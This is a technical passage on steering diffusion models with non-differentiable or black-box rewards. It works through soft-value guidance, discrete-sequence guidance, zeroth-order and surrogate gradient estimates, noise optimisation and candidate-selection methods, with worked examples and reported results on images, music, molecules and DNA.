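### A step reward worked through

Let x_0 be a single number with a standard normal distribution, and let λr be log 10 if x_0 exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. Tilting multiplies the weight of values above 1 by ten, which raises their total probability from 16% to 65%.

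Suppose the sampler has reached x_t = 0.5 at a signal fraction of ᾱ_t = 0.5. The possible clean samples given x_t have a normal distribution with mean √ᾱ_t x_t ≈ 0.35 and variance 1 − ᾱ_t = 0.5. Universal guidance evaluates the reward at the mean. Since 0.35 is below 1, the reward there is 0 and stays 0 when x_t moves slightly, so the gradient is 0.

The soft value takes the whole distribution into account. About 18% of the possible clean samples exceed 1, so

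V_t(x_t) = log(0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 10) = log(1 + 9 × 0.18) ≈ 0.96

Raising x_t shifts all the possible clean samples upwards and carries more of them past the threshold. The threshold lies 0.91 standard deviations above the mean, where the standard normal density is 0.263. In general, the probability of exceeding 1 rises with x_t at a rate of √(ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t)) times this density. The square root equals 1 here, which gives

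∇V_t(x_t) = 9 × 0.263 / (1 + 9 × 0.180) ≈ 0.90

The base model's score at this point is −0.5, and adding the ideal guidance changes it to 0.40. The sampler should therefore move towards the threshold, but with universal guidance it still moves towards zero.

The calculation used only the reward's two values, not its derivative. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the general result that averaging any function over Gaussian noise makes it differentiable everywhere. The ideal guidance therefore exists, but differentiating the reward is the wrong way to compute it.

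One might instead replace the step with a smooth curve, as de Lambilly and colleagues did for their neighbour counts. In this example, a steep logistic curve, log 10 / (1 + exp(−10(x_0 − 1))), gives a gradient of only 0.025 at x_t = 0.5. Replacing the 10 in the exponent with 2 raises the gradient to 0.55, but a sample at 0.35 then receives more than a fifth of the full score. The curve is either too steep to guide the sampler from a distance or too gentle to represent the reward accurately. The soft value avoids this trade-off because its smoothing comes from the uncertainty about x_0 and shrinks as the noise disappears.

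Guidance has to move samples that are far from the threshold early, while the noise is still high. At ᾱ_t = 0.99, the possible clean samples have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the ideal push is about 6.5 if the predicted clean sample is exactly on the threshold, but practically zero if it is still at 0.35.

### Which methods still work

Li and colleagues group classifier guidance, diffusion posterior sampling and universal guidance as methods that need a differentiable model. That model is the trained classifier in classifier guidance and the reward in the other two.

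A noise-trained classifier can therefore handle both flat and black-box rewards if it can learn a smooth predictor of the reward. In the step example, the training labels would record whether each x_0 exceeds 1, and a well-trained classifier would output 18% at x_t = 0.5. The sampler could then compute the soft value from this output and differentiate that value.

The predictor also has to estimate the soft value. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training objective, which minimises the squared error in predicting r(x_0) from the noisy state. This teaches the network the expected reward instead. In the step example, the push would be about 0.60 instead of 0.90. Li and colleagues generally recommend this objective anyway, because exp(λr) can become too large to fit when λ is high.

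Universal guidance has no such training stage, but it can still run if someone first fits a differentiable approximation of the flat or closed reward, as in *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026). Discrete data add another problem. The predicted clean sample is then a table of probabilities, such as 50% A and 50% T at one position, and a program that accepts only actual sequences cannot score it.

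Classifier-free guidance with reward labels avoids all three obstacles but requires retraining for each new reward. Schiff and colleagues adapt it to discrete data by combining probabilities instead of noise predictions. For each position, they raise the conditional probability to the power γ, multiply it by the unconditional probability raised to the power 1−γ, and normalise over the symbols. Suppose the unconditional model gives each DNA letter a probability of 25%, while the conditional model gives A 40% and the others 20% each. At γ = 2, the probability of A becomes 57%.

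### Guidance by enumeration

When a separate predictor guides a discrete model, Bayes' rule makes the guided probability of a next sequence proportional to its base probability times p(y | x_{t−1}), where y is the target property. Normalising this requires a sum over every possible next sequence. With L positions and K symbols there are K^L of them, or about 10^301 for a DNA sequence of 500 letters. Continuous guidance avoids this sum because the normalising constant does not depend on x and so disappears from the gradient.

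Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models*, avoid the sum by letting time run continuously. The noise affects each position independently, so the probability that two positions change at exactly the same moment is zero. At any instant, the sequence either stays as it is or changes in one position. The base model assigns a rate to each of these changes, which is its probability per unit of time. Guidance multiplies the rate of changing the sequence x into x′ by

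p(y | x′) / p(y | x)

where both probabilities come from a predictor trained on noisy sequences. If the current sequence has a 20% chance of ending up with the property and putting a G in position 7 would raise this to 30%, guidance makes that change 1.5 times as fast. A change that would lower the chance to 10% becomes half as fast.

For a general reward, the factor is exp(V_t(x′) − V_t(x)), so differences in soft value between neighbouring sequences replace the gradient. Uehara and colleagues show that with exact soft values these rates lead to the tilted distribution. They also note that the value model need not be differentiable, since the sampler only evaluates it.

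Each of the L positions can change to K−1 other symbols, so one sampling step takes L(K−1) + 1 evaluations, including one for the current sequence. That is 1,501 evaluations for 500 DNA letters and about 50 million for a text of 1,000 tokens (words or word pieces) with a vocabulary of 50,000. A masked model needs fewer evaluations as sampling proceeds because it does not change symbols it has already revealed.

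Guidance by enumeration is exact only in continuous time, but practical samplers take finite steps and may change several positions at once. Schiff and colleagues work directly with finite steps and assume that, given the current sequence, the guided choices at different positions are independent. *CtrlDiff* (2025) makes a similar simplification for text by assuming that the classifier's output depends mainly on the position being changed.

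This assumption can cause errors, as a two-letter example shows. Suppose the target is a matching pair, AA or TT, and the base model chooses A or T for each position with equal probability. Revealing an A in the first position leaves the chance of a match at one half, so guidance does not change the rate of that reveal. After that, guidance doubles the rate of an A in the second position and reduces the rate of a T to zero, so the letters always match. If the sampler reveals both letters in the same step, it chooses them independently, and half the pairs do not match.

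### The first-order shortcut

Nisonoff and colleagues also offer a cheaper version. A neural network usually receives each symbol as a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the symbol present and 0 for the rest. The network accepts any numbers as input, so one can differentiate it even though real sequences contain only zeros and ones. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

log p(y | x′) − log p(y | x) ≈ (x′ − x)ᵀ ∇ log p(y | x)

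One forward and one backward pass through the predictor estimate the effect of every single-symbol change, replacing all L(K−1) + 1 evaluations. *ProteinGuide* (2025), which applies the method to protein design, also uses this shortcut to save computation. But the shortcut uses gradients, so the predictor must again be differentiable.

The linear approximation also loses its usual justification. In continuous diffusion, it becomes more accurate as the steps get smaller, but replacing one letter with another is always a jump of the same size. Let u be the input for the letter G at some position, and suppose two predictors' log probabilities are identical except that one contains the term 3u and the other 3u². The predictors agree on every real sequence, because u is always 0 or 1. Starting from u = 0, however, the approximation estimates that adding a G raises the log probability by 3 for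 the first predictor and by 0 for the second. The estimate depends on how the network behaves between real sequences, where it has no training data. Uehara and colleagues note that the approximation has no formal guarantee on discrete data.

In practice it often works well. Nisonoff and colleagues guided molecule strings towards a chosen number of rings or a chosen lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat). Exact guidance came at least as close to the targets as the shortcut. For DNA sequences of 500 letters, the two methods performed about equally well across eight cell types. The ring-count result is direct evidence that a learned predictor can overcome all three obstacles at once, although stronger guidance produced fewer valid molecules.

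Nisonoff and colleagues also generated sequences for eight proteins and counted those predicted to fold correctly and be at least as stable as the natural protein. Exact guidance matched or beat every other method on seven of the eight proteins, and the shortcut did better on the eighth. They suspect the noise-trained predictor was wrong there, in which case following it more closely would make the results worse.

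### Avoiding both enumeration and the shortcut

*Discrete Guidance Matching* (Wan, Ouyang et al., 2025) trains a guidance network that outputs a correction for every symbol at every position in a single pass. Each correction estimates the average of exp(λr) over clean sequences with that symbol in that position, given the current noisy sequence. Training uses only the reward's values, but each new reward needs a new guidance network.

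Wan and colleagues tested their method on a 33-by-33 grid, where they could compute the tilted distribution. At high guidance strengths, their samples stayed closer to it than those from Nisonoff and colleagues' method. Like continuous guidance, that method wrongly raises the average class probability to a power instead of averaging the probabilities after raising each to that power. On a real image model, Wan and colleagues' method raised the overall GenEval score only from 0.77 to 0.78, and the score for generating the right number of objects fell from 0.56 to 0.53, even though GenEval was part of the reward.

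Dou and colleagues differentiate the reward model directly and train no extra network. They sample complete sequences from the denoiser's predicted probabilities and score them, then compute the gradient as if each letter were a weighted mixture of letters. Backpropagating through the denoiser as well was numerically unstable. In a DNA model, some directions in the denoiser's derivatives were 10,000 to 100,000 times stronger than others. Dou and colleagues therefore skip backpropagation through the denoiser and apply the gradient directly to its logits.

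They also built a version that uses only the reward's values, so the two can be compared directly to see how much the gradient helps. On DNA design, the gradient version reached a predicted activity of 7.04 with 5 reward evaluations per step, while the version without gradients reached 5.21 with 20. Unguided sequences scored 0.17. But on small molecules, the version without gradients came closer to the target on all six chemical properties.

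## Estimating a gradient from reward scores

The ideal guidance ∇V_t depends only on the reward's values, so a sampler can estimate it by scoring samples. But this requires many scores, because an image has thousands of coordinates and each score measures only the quality of the whole image.

### Guidance as a covariance

Write w = exp(λ r(x_0)) for the weight of a clean sample, so that V_t(x_t) = log E[w | x_t] and

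∇V_t(x_t) = ∇E[w | x_t] / E[w | x_t]

By Bayes' rule, E[w | x_t] is the integral of w p(x_0) p(x_t | x_0) over x_0, divided by p_t(x_t). The weight w does not depend on x_t, so only the two noisy densities need differentiating. *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* proves that the result, for any bounded function of x_0, is a covariance:

∇E[w | x_t] = Cov(w, ∇log p(x_t | x_0) | x_t)

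The density p(x_t | x_0) is Gaussian, and the gradient of its log is (√ᾱ_t x_0 − x_t)/(1−ᾱ_t). Only x_0 varies once x_t is given, so

∇V_t(x_t) = (√ᾱ_t / (1−ᾱ_t)) × Cov(w, x_0 | x_t) / E[w | x_t]
= (√ᾱ_t / (1−ᾱ_t)) × (E[w x_0 | x_t] / E[w | x_t] − E[x_0 | x_t])

The last bracket is the reward-weighted average of x_0 minus its plain average, the same expression that Tweedie's formula gave.

The step reward with x_t = 0.5 and ᾱ_t = 0.5 provides a check. The 18% of possible clean samples above the threshold average 1.38 and have weight 10, while the other 82% average 0.13 and have weight 1. The weighted average is 0.99 and the plain average is 0.35, a difference of 0.64. Multiplying by √0.5/0.5 ≈ 1.41 gives 0.90, as before.

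Finishing the denoising many times for every guided step would be too slow, so practical methods use samples that take less computation. When λ is small, w is close to 1 + λr, and the bracket is close to λ Cov(r, x_0 | x_t). Several of the estimates below are also covariances between the reward and the samples.

### Fitting a surrogate

Another approach is to fit a differentiable model, called a surrogate, to reward scores and follow its gradient. In *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict exp(λ r(x_0)) from the noisy image x_t by minimizing squared error. The best possible prediction is E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t], and the gradient of its log is exactly the ideal guidance, whether or not r is differentiable.

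A surrogate can also be smoother than the reward it replaces. When Ouyang and colleagues guided an image model with the gradient of PickScore, a learned model of human preferences, weak guidance changed almost nothing and strong guidance produced artefacts. They argue that the shape of a given reward is hard to change, but a network can be regularised while it is being trained. They add a loss term that pushes the guided score towards the score of preferred images.

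Guidance can move samples to regions where the surrogate has no data and its predictions are wrong. Suppose the true reward is 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1, and all the scored samples lie between 0 and 0.5. A straight line with a slope of 1.5 fits them well. At x = 3, this line predicts a reward of about 4.5, but the true reward is −3. The base model limits how far samples can move, but strong guidance weakens that limit. Scoring the new samples and refitting the surrogate would reveal the error.

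### BREAD: learning from about fifty scores

BREAD, a method from November 2026, refits its surrogate after every sample. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the reward of a new sample from the scores of similar ones and also estimates its own uncertainty. Let y be the list of scores so far, K the matrix of similarities between the scored samples, k(x) the similarities between x and each of them, and τ² the variance of the noise in the scores. The prediction and its variance are

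μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y
σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where κ(x, x) is the variance before any scoring. Both are differentiable in x if the similarity function is. To keep the problem small, BREAD compares features instead of raw samples, such as the 768 numbers in an image's CLIP embedding.

Each round generates one sample by universal guidance, scores it and refits the Gaussian process. Universal guidance uses the gradient of this surrogate at the predicted clean sample. One version of BREAD follows the gradient of the log probability of reaching a target score. The other follows the gradient of μ(x) plus a multiple of σ(x), which steers sampling toward samples whose reward is uncertain. Exploring beyond the data is useful here because the next score corrects the surrogate there.

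*High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* compares methods over about 30 rounds, after an initial 20 scored samples. For one prompt, an unguided image scored 0.31 on ImageReward, another model of human preferences, and universal guidance with the exact gradient reached 1.61. BREAD reached 1.29 in round 21 when aiming for a target score, and 1.75 in round 11 with the uncertainty bonus. In simulated control of a fusion reactor, BREAD with the bonus matched exact-gradient guidance. The detector that defined success was only 72% accurate on simulated runs, so the result is weak evidence about a real reactor.

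BREAD treated ImageReward and the fusion simulator as black boxes, although both are neural networks and could be differentiated. The docking program Vina was a more realistic test because it provides no gradient. For both proteins tested, BREAD found better docking scores than its competitors, including a method that drew ten unguided candidates per round and scored the one the Gaussian process rated most promising.

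BREAD's theoretical guarantee is weaker. A bound on the distance between its samples and their target distribution depends on the surrogate's largest error anywhere in the sample space, which is hard to control with only fifty scores. The bound also multiplies this error by a factor that grows like exp(1/(2τ²)) for rewards between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.1 the factor exceeds 10²¹. Since the distance can never exceed 1, the bound is then informative only if the surrogate's error is extremely small.

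### Perturb, score and average

Zeroth-order methods fit no model. They perturb a sample in random directions and give more weight to the directions that raise the reward. Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025), in *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, use the formula

∇r(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i [(r(x + hε_i) − r(x − hε_i)) / (2h)] ε_i

where the ε_i are N standard Gaussian vectors and h sets the size of the perturbation. On average, this gives the gradient of a smoothed reward, the mean of r over Gaussian noise of size h. For a flat reward, h must be large enough for some perturbations to cross a threshold, or every estimate will be zero.

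The number of dimensions causes a more serious problem. Take a linear reward whose gradient g has length 1, so that each direction receives the weight gᵀε_i. Along g, the estimate averages squared Gaussian numbers and comes out near 1. In each of the other d − 1 directions, it averages products of independent Gaussian numbers, which leaves random error with variance 1/N. The random part therefore has length of about √(d/N), and the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about

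1 / √(1 + d/N) = √(N / (N + d))

Stable Diffusion's compressed image has d = 16,384 numbers. With N = 16 directions, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.03, so the two are almost perpendicular. Reaching 0.5 would take about 5,500 directions. The random parts of the estimates partly cancel over many steps, but meanwhile they push the image in directions unrelated to the reward.

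UniCoDe, the method of Goyal and colleagues, shows what this costs. It nudges four parallel samples along the reward's gradient and, every few steps, continues from the better ones. Its main competitor, CoDe, only selects. The figures are relative to one unguided Stable Diffusion sample:

| Reward | Method | Reward reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score, exact gradient | CoDe, 40 candidates | 1.19 | 180 |
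| Aesthetic score, exact gradient | UniCoDe, 4 candidates | 1.60 | 37 |
| JPEG compressibility, estimated gradient | CoDe, 40 candidates | 3.22 | 46 |
| JPEG compressibility, estimated gradient | UniCoDe, 4 candidates | 3.22 | 239 |

With an exact gradient, UniCoDe reached a higher reward than plain selection in a fifth of the time. For JPEG compressibility, which rewards small image files and has no gradient, it only matched plain selection's reward and took five times as long. Goyal and colleagues conclude that selection is more practical for such rewards, and suggest using surrogates to regain the benefit of gradients.

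### Direct Noise Optimization

Most random perturbations of an image only add grain, but perturbing the noise from which the model generates the image changes the image in ways the model has learned. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) base their method on this difference in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*.

Once every random number in the sampler is fixed, the finished image is a function M(z) of the noise z. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) draws z as usual, generates the image, and then repeatedly changes z to increase the reward r(M(z)). With the deterministic DDIM sampler, z is only the starting noise x_T. Tang and colleagues use a random version of DDIM with 50 steps and also optimise the noise added at every step, which gives finer control and raised the reward faster in their tests.

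For a differentiable reward, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to z as Jᵀ∇r(x), where x = M(z) and J is the matrix of derivatives of M. With exact gradients, three minutes of optimisation on one graphics card raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 7.20. Best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten minutes, and an ordinary sample takes two seconds.

A black-box reward hides ∇r, but the denoiser is still an open, differentiable network, so J remains available. A hybrid gradient estimates only the missing factor and backpropagates through the sampler for the rest. Tang and colleagues compare three estimators, with the number of samples set so that each step takes about the same time:

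| Estimator | What it perturbs | Backpropagates through the sampler | Samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD | Noise | No | 16 |
| Hybrid-1 | Finished image | Yes | 8 |
| Hybrid-2 | Noise, then compares the finished images | Yes | 4 |

Hybrid-1 has to score images with added grain, which a reward model may never have seen. Hybrid-2 avoids this by generating a complete image x_i = M(z + hε_i) from each perturbed noise vector. With q such images, its estimate is

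H = (1/q) Σ_i (r(x_i) − r(x)) (x_i − x)

This is again a covariance between reward and sample around the current image. Backpropagating H through the sampler gives the corresponding change in z.

Tang and colleagues describe H as roughly proportional to ∇r(x), but this holds only in special cases. For small h, x_i − x is close to hJε_i, and averaging gives H ≈ h² J Jᵀ ∇r(x). The factor J Jᵀ strengthens changes that the model makes easily and suppresses those it rarely makes. H still points uphill, because its inner product with ∇r(x) is h²‖Jᵀ∇r(x)‖², which is never negative. The distortion may help, because it confines random error to changes the model can make. If images varied in only 100 directions, all equally strongly, four samples would give a cosine similarity of about 0.2, compared with 0.016 in all 16,384 dimensions.

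Hybrid-2 improved fastest and ended with the highest reward on both JPEG compressibility and an aesthetic score treated as a black box. ZO-SGD was slowest, even though its curve showed the best reward so far and the others showed the current reward. Hybrid-1 did poorly on the aesthetic score, probably because of the grain. Exact gradients still needed far fewer steps than any estimate.

A reward that is a count remains difficult for DNO. With all the noise fixed, M(z) is a single image rather than an average over possible outcomes, so the count stays constant over ranges of z and then jumps. The guarantee that each small gradient step raises the expected reward doesn't apply, because it assumes that r(M(z)) is smooth. Hybrid-2 can make progress only if its perturbations are large enough to change the count.

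### Keeping the noise natural

DNO maximises the reward instead of sampling from the tilted distribution, and it has no KL term to keep it near the base model. Tang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a black duck and optimised the image's brightness. After about 20 steps the duck looked blue, and after 50 it was white. They trace such failures to noise vectors that a Gaussian would almost never produce, so the denoiser was never trained on them.

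Probability density is no help in detecting them, since the all-zero vector has the highest density of all and yields an image with nothing recognisable in it. The test instead checks whether z has the statistics of Gaussian noise. It cuts z into m short pieces z_i of length k (k = 2 works well) and computes

a = ‖(1/m) Σ_i z_i‖ and b = ‖(1/m) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ − I‖

For real Gaussian noise, both are close to zero. Standard inequalities bound the probability of values at least this large:

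p_1(a) = min{2 exp(−m a² / (2k)), 1}
p_2(b) = min{2 exp(−m (max{√(1+b) − 1 − √(k/m), 0})² / 2), 1}

The published formulas have a maximum in place of the outer minimum, which would make every bound at least 1. Suppose z has 800,000 entries, and the entries in both positions of the pieces average 0.01 instead of 0. Then a² = 0.0002 and p_1 is about 4 in a billion, so the shift is practically impossible by chance, even though it is invisible in any single entry.

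Shuffling the entries of Gaussian noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so the test can also catch patterns such as repeated blocks by examining many random shuffles. The full objective is

r(M(z)) + c × E[log p_1(a) + log p_2(b)]

where the average runs over shuffles, 100 per step in practice, and c sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 1, optimisation for brightness was slightly slower, but the images matched their prompts much better at the same reward. For models of human preference, which already penalise strange images to some extent, c = 0.1 was enough. The black-box experiments ran without the penalty, so they do not show how well it works with estimated gradients.

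### How much the estimated direction adds

*Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also searches in noise space, but without backpropagation. Its method, RTS, scores three neighbours of the current noise vector, each kept at the same length as the original so that it remains plausible noise. RTS weights the direction to each neighbour by the change in reward, adds the three together, and biases the next three neighbours towards the sum. It first improves the starting noise, then the noise at the six intermediate steps where the sample's path bends most.

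With the image model FLUX and a budget of 1,000 network calls, RTS reached a GenEval score of 0.754, compared with 0.710 for best-of-N and 0.721 for Feynman-Kac steering, a particle method. The unguided model scored 0.652 with 50 calls. All three methods used ImageReward to guide their search, so GenEval was a separate check.

Three neighbours give very little information about a gradient in thousands of dimensions, and an ablation of RTS suggests that most of the improvement in reward comes from simply keeping good candidates. The unguided model scored 0.92 on ImageReward. Searching the starting noise with only random neighbours raised the score to 1.44, and adding rounds that follow the estimated direction raised it to 1.47. Those rounds had a proportionally larger effect on GenEval, raising it from 0.732 to 0.754.

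### Correcting token predictions

A discrete model offers a smaller space in which to estimate. At each step, it predicts a probability for every symbol at every position, computed from scores called logits. The gradient-free method of Dou and colleagues samples n complete sequences from these probabilities, scores them and adjusts the logits. It uses the policy gradient, a standard formula from reinforcement learning:

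∇E[r(x)] = E[r(x) ∇log p(x | x_t)]

where the gradient is with respect to the logits. To reduce random error, the method replaces each reward by an advantage A_i, the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If the model gives a symbol probability p at one position, the derivative of log p(x_i | x_t) with respect to that symbol's logit is 1 − p when sequence i contains the symbol there and −p when it does not. The advantages add up to zero, so the terms with p cancel and the logit changes by λ/n times the sum of A_i over the sequences that contain the symbol at that position. For example, if 5 of 20 sequences have a G in position 7 and their average advantage is 0.8, the logit of G rises by 0.2λ. This change in the logit is the discrete counterpart of the covariance between reward and clean sample.

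A DNA sequence of 200 letters has 600 free probabilities, three per position. If the formula for Gaussian perturbations carries over roughly, a gradient estimated from 20 sequences has a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with the true gradient, six times the similarity from 16 perturbations of a compressed image. Every perturbation is a real sequence, so the reward program can score it, although early in sampling the letters may not fit together well.

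On DNA design, the policy-gradient version reached a predicted activity of 5.21, higher than the 4.84 of the best competing selection method. Both used the same number of reward evaluations, but the selection method needed 20 denoiser calls per step instead of one. In protein design, a sequence counted as a success if it was predicted to be stable and to fold into the intended shape. The success rate was 34% without guidance, 70% with the policy gradient and 82% with the reward's own gradient.

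On small molecules, the policy gradient did better than the reward's own gradient, with average errors in heat capacity of 1.53 and 2.23 respectively. This is possibly because small molecules have few atoms to choose, so the estimate has little random error, while the gradient version uses weighted mixtures of atom types, which introduce a bias that more samples do not remove. The rewards in all three experiments were neural networks treated as black boxes, so the experiments tested the estimator without a gradient but not with a real simulator.

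## Picking the best candidate at each step

Most of the reward gain from the search in noise space came from keeping good candidates, and little came from the estimated direction. A sampler can therefore drop the gradient and instead generate several candidates, score them and continue from the best one. This requires only the ranking of the scores, so the reward can be a count or the output of an outside program.

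### Best-of-N and rare targets

Best-of-N generates N complete samples with the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. To see how far this moves the distribution, assume that no two samples have the same reward, and let u be the share of base samples that score below a given sample. That sample wins if the other N−1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its base probability by N u^(N−1). Averaging the log of this factor over the winners gives the KL divergence from the base model:

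KL = log N − (N−1)/N

The formula gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1000. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that this widely used formula is only an upper bound, because samples can tie. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-N can at most put all the probability on the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, however large N is. Counts and pass/fail tests produce many ties, so the bound can be very loose for them. The proof covers models with finitely many outputs, and Beirami and colleagues credit later work with extending it to diffusion models.

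Best-of-N is an inefficient way to find rare samples. If one in 1,000 samples from the base model meets the target, reaching a 90% chance of finding one takes about 2,300 samples. Most of that computation goes into finishing samples that went wrong early.

Selecting candidates during sampling can take far less computation than choosing among finished samples. Suppose a sample has ten independent features, each settled at a different stage and each correct half the time. All ten are correct in one sample out of 1,024, so best-of-4 succeeds about 0.4% of the time. A sampler that draws four candidates at each stage and keeps a correct one whenever there is one gets each feature right with probability 15/16, and all ten with probability 52%. Both methods use the computation of four complete samples. However, the sampler must be able to identify a promising candidate while it is still noisy.

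### Stochastic control guidance

*Symbolic Music Generation with Non-Differentiable Rule Guided Diffusion* introduced stochastic control guidance (SCG), which applies this idea at each denoising step:

1. From x_t, draw n candidates for x_{t−1}. They share the mean of the ordinary DDPM step but have different random noise.
2. Run the network on each candidate to get its predicted clean sample.
3. Compute the loss of each prediction, keep the candidate with the lowest loss and continue from there.

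The method comes from path integral control, a theory of steering noisy systems. Let ℓ(x_0) be the loss of a finished sample, so that λr = −ℓ. The controller may add a push u to the sampler's random increments dw, but it pays ½‖u‖² per unit of time on top of the final loss. The expected total payment for pushing equals the KL divergence between steered and unsteered paths, so this is the same trade-off that defines the tilted distribution. The best push is

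u dt = E[exp(−ℓ(x_0)) dw | x_t] / E[exp(−ℓ(x_0)) | x_t]

This is an average of the possible next increments, each weighted by how well the runs that begin with it turn out. Computing it exactly would be too slow.

SCG computes the loss on the predicted clean sample instead of a finished one, and it takes the single best increment instead of the weighted average. It uses that increment as both the push and the fresh noise. Taking the best increment corresponds to dividing the loss by a number K and letting K shrink to zero. If two increments lead to losses of 1 and 2, their weights are 73% and 27% at K = 1, but at K = 0.1 the better one has more than 99.99%. Shrinking K to zero amounts to raising λ without limit, so SCG searches for a low loss and does not sample from the tilted distribution at a chosen λ.

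The paper justifies the first replacement by arguing that the best sample reachable from a candidate scores at least as well as the candidate's predicted clean sample. This argument can fail because the prediction is an average of the reachable samples, and it may meet the target even when none of them does.

### Generating piano music that follows rules

The music study tested SCG with a diffusion model that generates 10-second piano pieces. It used three rules: a pitch histogram, which is differentiable; note density, which is a count; and a chord progression, which an outside program extracts from the piece. The targets for each rule came from 200 test-set pieces. SCG used 16 candidates per step.

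The study compared SCG with a noise-trained classifier and with two versions of DPS. One version differentiated the rule itself, and the other differentiated a surrogate. These are the average losses:

| Method | Pitch histogram | Note density | Chord progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.018 | 2.486 | 0.831 |
| DPS, gradient of the rule | 0.010 | 2.508 | not possible |
| DPS, gradient of a surrogate | 0.001 | 1.261 | 0.414 |
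| Classifier guidance | 0.005 | 0.698 | 0.723 |
| SCG | 0.003 | 0.131 | 0.273 |

SCG did best on the two non-differentiable rules. The surrogate for the pitch histogram, which is differentiable, did better than SCG and was easier to train than the surrogates for the other two rules. The comparison therefore partly reflects how hard it is to train a network to count notes or recognise chords.

Selection was slow. Generating four pieces took 1,243 seconds with SCG, compared with 48 seconds with the classifier and 25 seconds without guidance. Using only 4 candidates cut SCG's time to 278 seconds but raised its note-density loss to 0.318. Combining classifier guidance with selection among 4 candidates gave a lower loss of 0.151 in 302 seconds. With 16 candidates, the combination reached 0.064, the lowest loss in the study. The classifier moves all the candidates in roughly the right direction,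 and selection corrects some of its errors.

Much of SCG's running time came from the 1,000 denoising steps. With a stochastic version of DDIM and 25 steps, SCG reached a loss of 0.428 in 41 seconds. The classifier reached 0.698 in 48 seconds, but it ran with 1,000 steps and might also have worked with fewer. The baselines did not include best-of-N, even though the time SCG took with 16 candidates would have been enough to generate about 49 unguided pieces per target.

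The timing of the selection also mattered. SCG skipped the first 250 steps because the predicted pieces were still nearly empty at that point and all candidates had almost the same loss. Selecting only between steps 750 and 400 gave a loss of 0.458, compared with 1.297 for selecting only in the last 400 steps. The later steps add less noise, so their candidates differ less.

More candidates slightly reduced musical quality, measured as the overlap between generated and real music in attributes such as pitch range. The overlap fell from 0.873 with 4 candidates to 0.842 with 16, possibly because a piece can match the requested density while its pitches get worse. In a small listening test with 12 pieces, experienced listeners still rated SCG above classifier guidance and DPS for rule-following, creativity, coherence and overall quality.

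Following all three rules at once was harder for SCG because a single candidate had to satisfy all of them. Its note-density loss rose to 0.466 and its chord loss to 0.446. Adding the classifiers' gradients lowered these losses to 0.148 and 0.284.

### Soft value-based decoding

Li and colleagues approximate the ideal steered step by sampling. Their method, soft value-based decoding (SVDD), draws M candidates from the base model and picks one at random with probability

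exp(V_{t−1}(x^i)) / Σ_j exp(V_{t−1}(x^j))

With exact soft values, this approaches the ideal step as M grows. The candidates are drawn from the base model, so their weights only need the exponential factor. If they come from another proposal q, such as a step guided by a surrogate's gradient, each weight must also be multiplied by p(x^i | x_t) / q(x^i | x_t) to correct for the difference.

By default, however, SVDD keeps the candidate with the highest value. Uehara and colleagues describe this as a beam search and point out that it is less short-sighted than it seems, because an exact soft value already accounts for everything that could happen later, although in practice the values are estimates.

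SVDD can estimate these values in two ways. It can train a network on runs of the base model to predict the final reward from the noisy state. Since the sampler never differentiates this network, the network can use non-differentiable features such as molecular fingerprints. SVDD can also compute the reward of the predicted clean sample, which requires no training. With this second estimate and the default greedy choice, SVDD is the same algorithm as SCG.

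Li and colleagues tested both versions with 10 candidates per step on molecules, DNA and RNA, and gave best-of-N about the same computing time. The table shows median rewards, where higher is better, with docking scores for four proteins:

| Reward | Base model | Best-of-N | SVDD, trained predictor | SVDD, predicted clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, parp1 | 7.15 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 11.40 |
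| Docking, 5ht1b | 7.20 | 9.65 | 10.50 | 10.50 |
| Docking, jak2 | 7.05 | 8.85 | 10.65 | 10.30 |
| Docking, braf | 7.20 | 9.20 | 10.00 | 9.65 |
| Drug-likeness | 0.656 | 0.835 | 0.852 | 0.848 |
| Ease of synthesis | 0.652 | 0.834 | 0.935 | 0.925 |
| DNA activity in liver cells | 0.12 | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.35 |
| Ribosome load of RNA | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.21 |

The docking results are the most relevant to black-box rewards, because QuickVina 2, a docking program, computed the scores. DPS hardly improved on the base model in docking, with medians between 7.30 and 7.50. The DNA and RNA rewards are neural network predictions, so those gains are not laboratory measurements.

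SVDD's advantage over best-of-N ranged from almost nothing on drug-likeness to nearly threefold on DNA activity. On the aesthetic score of images, SVDD with the trained predictor did worse than best-of-N.

These comparisons also don't account for how many reward evaluations each method uses. Scoring 10 predicted clean samples at each of 1,000 steps takes 10,000 docking runs per molecule, while best-of-N needs one run per finished molecule. If the reward is slow to compute, the trained predictor is more practical, because sampling no longer calls the docking program.

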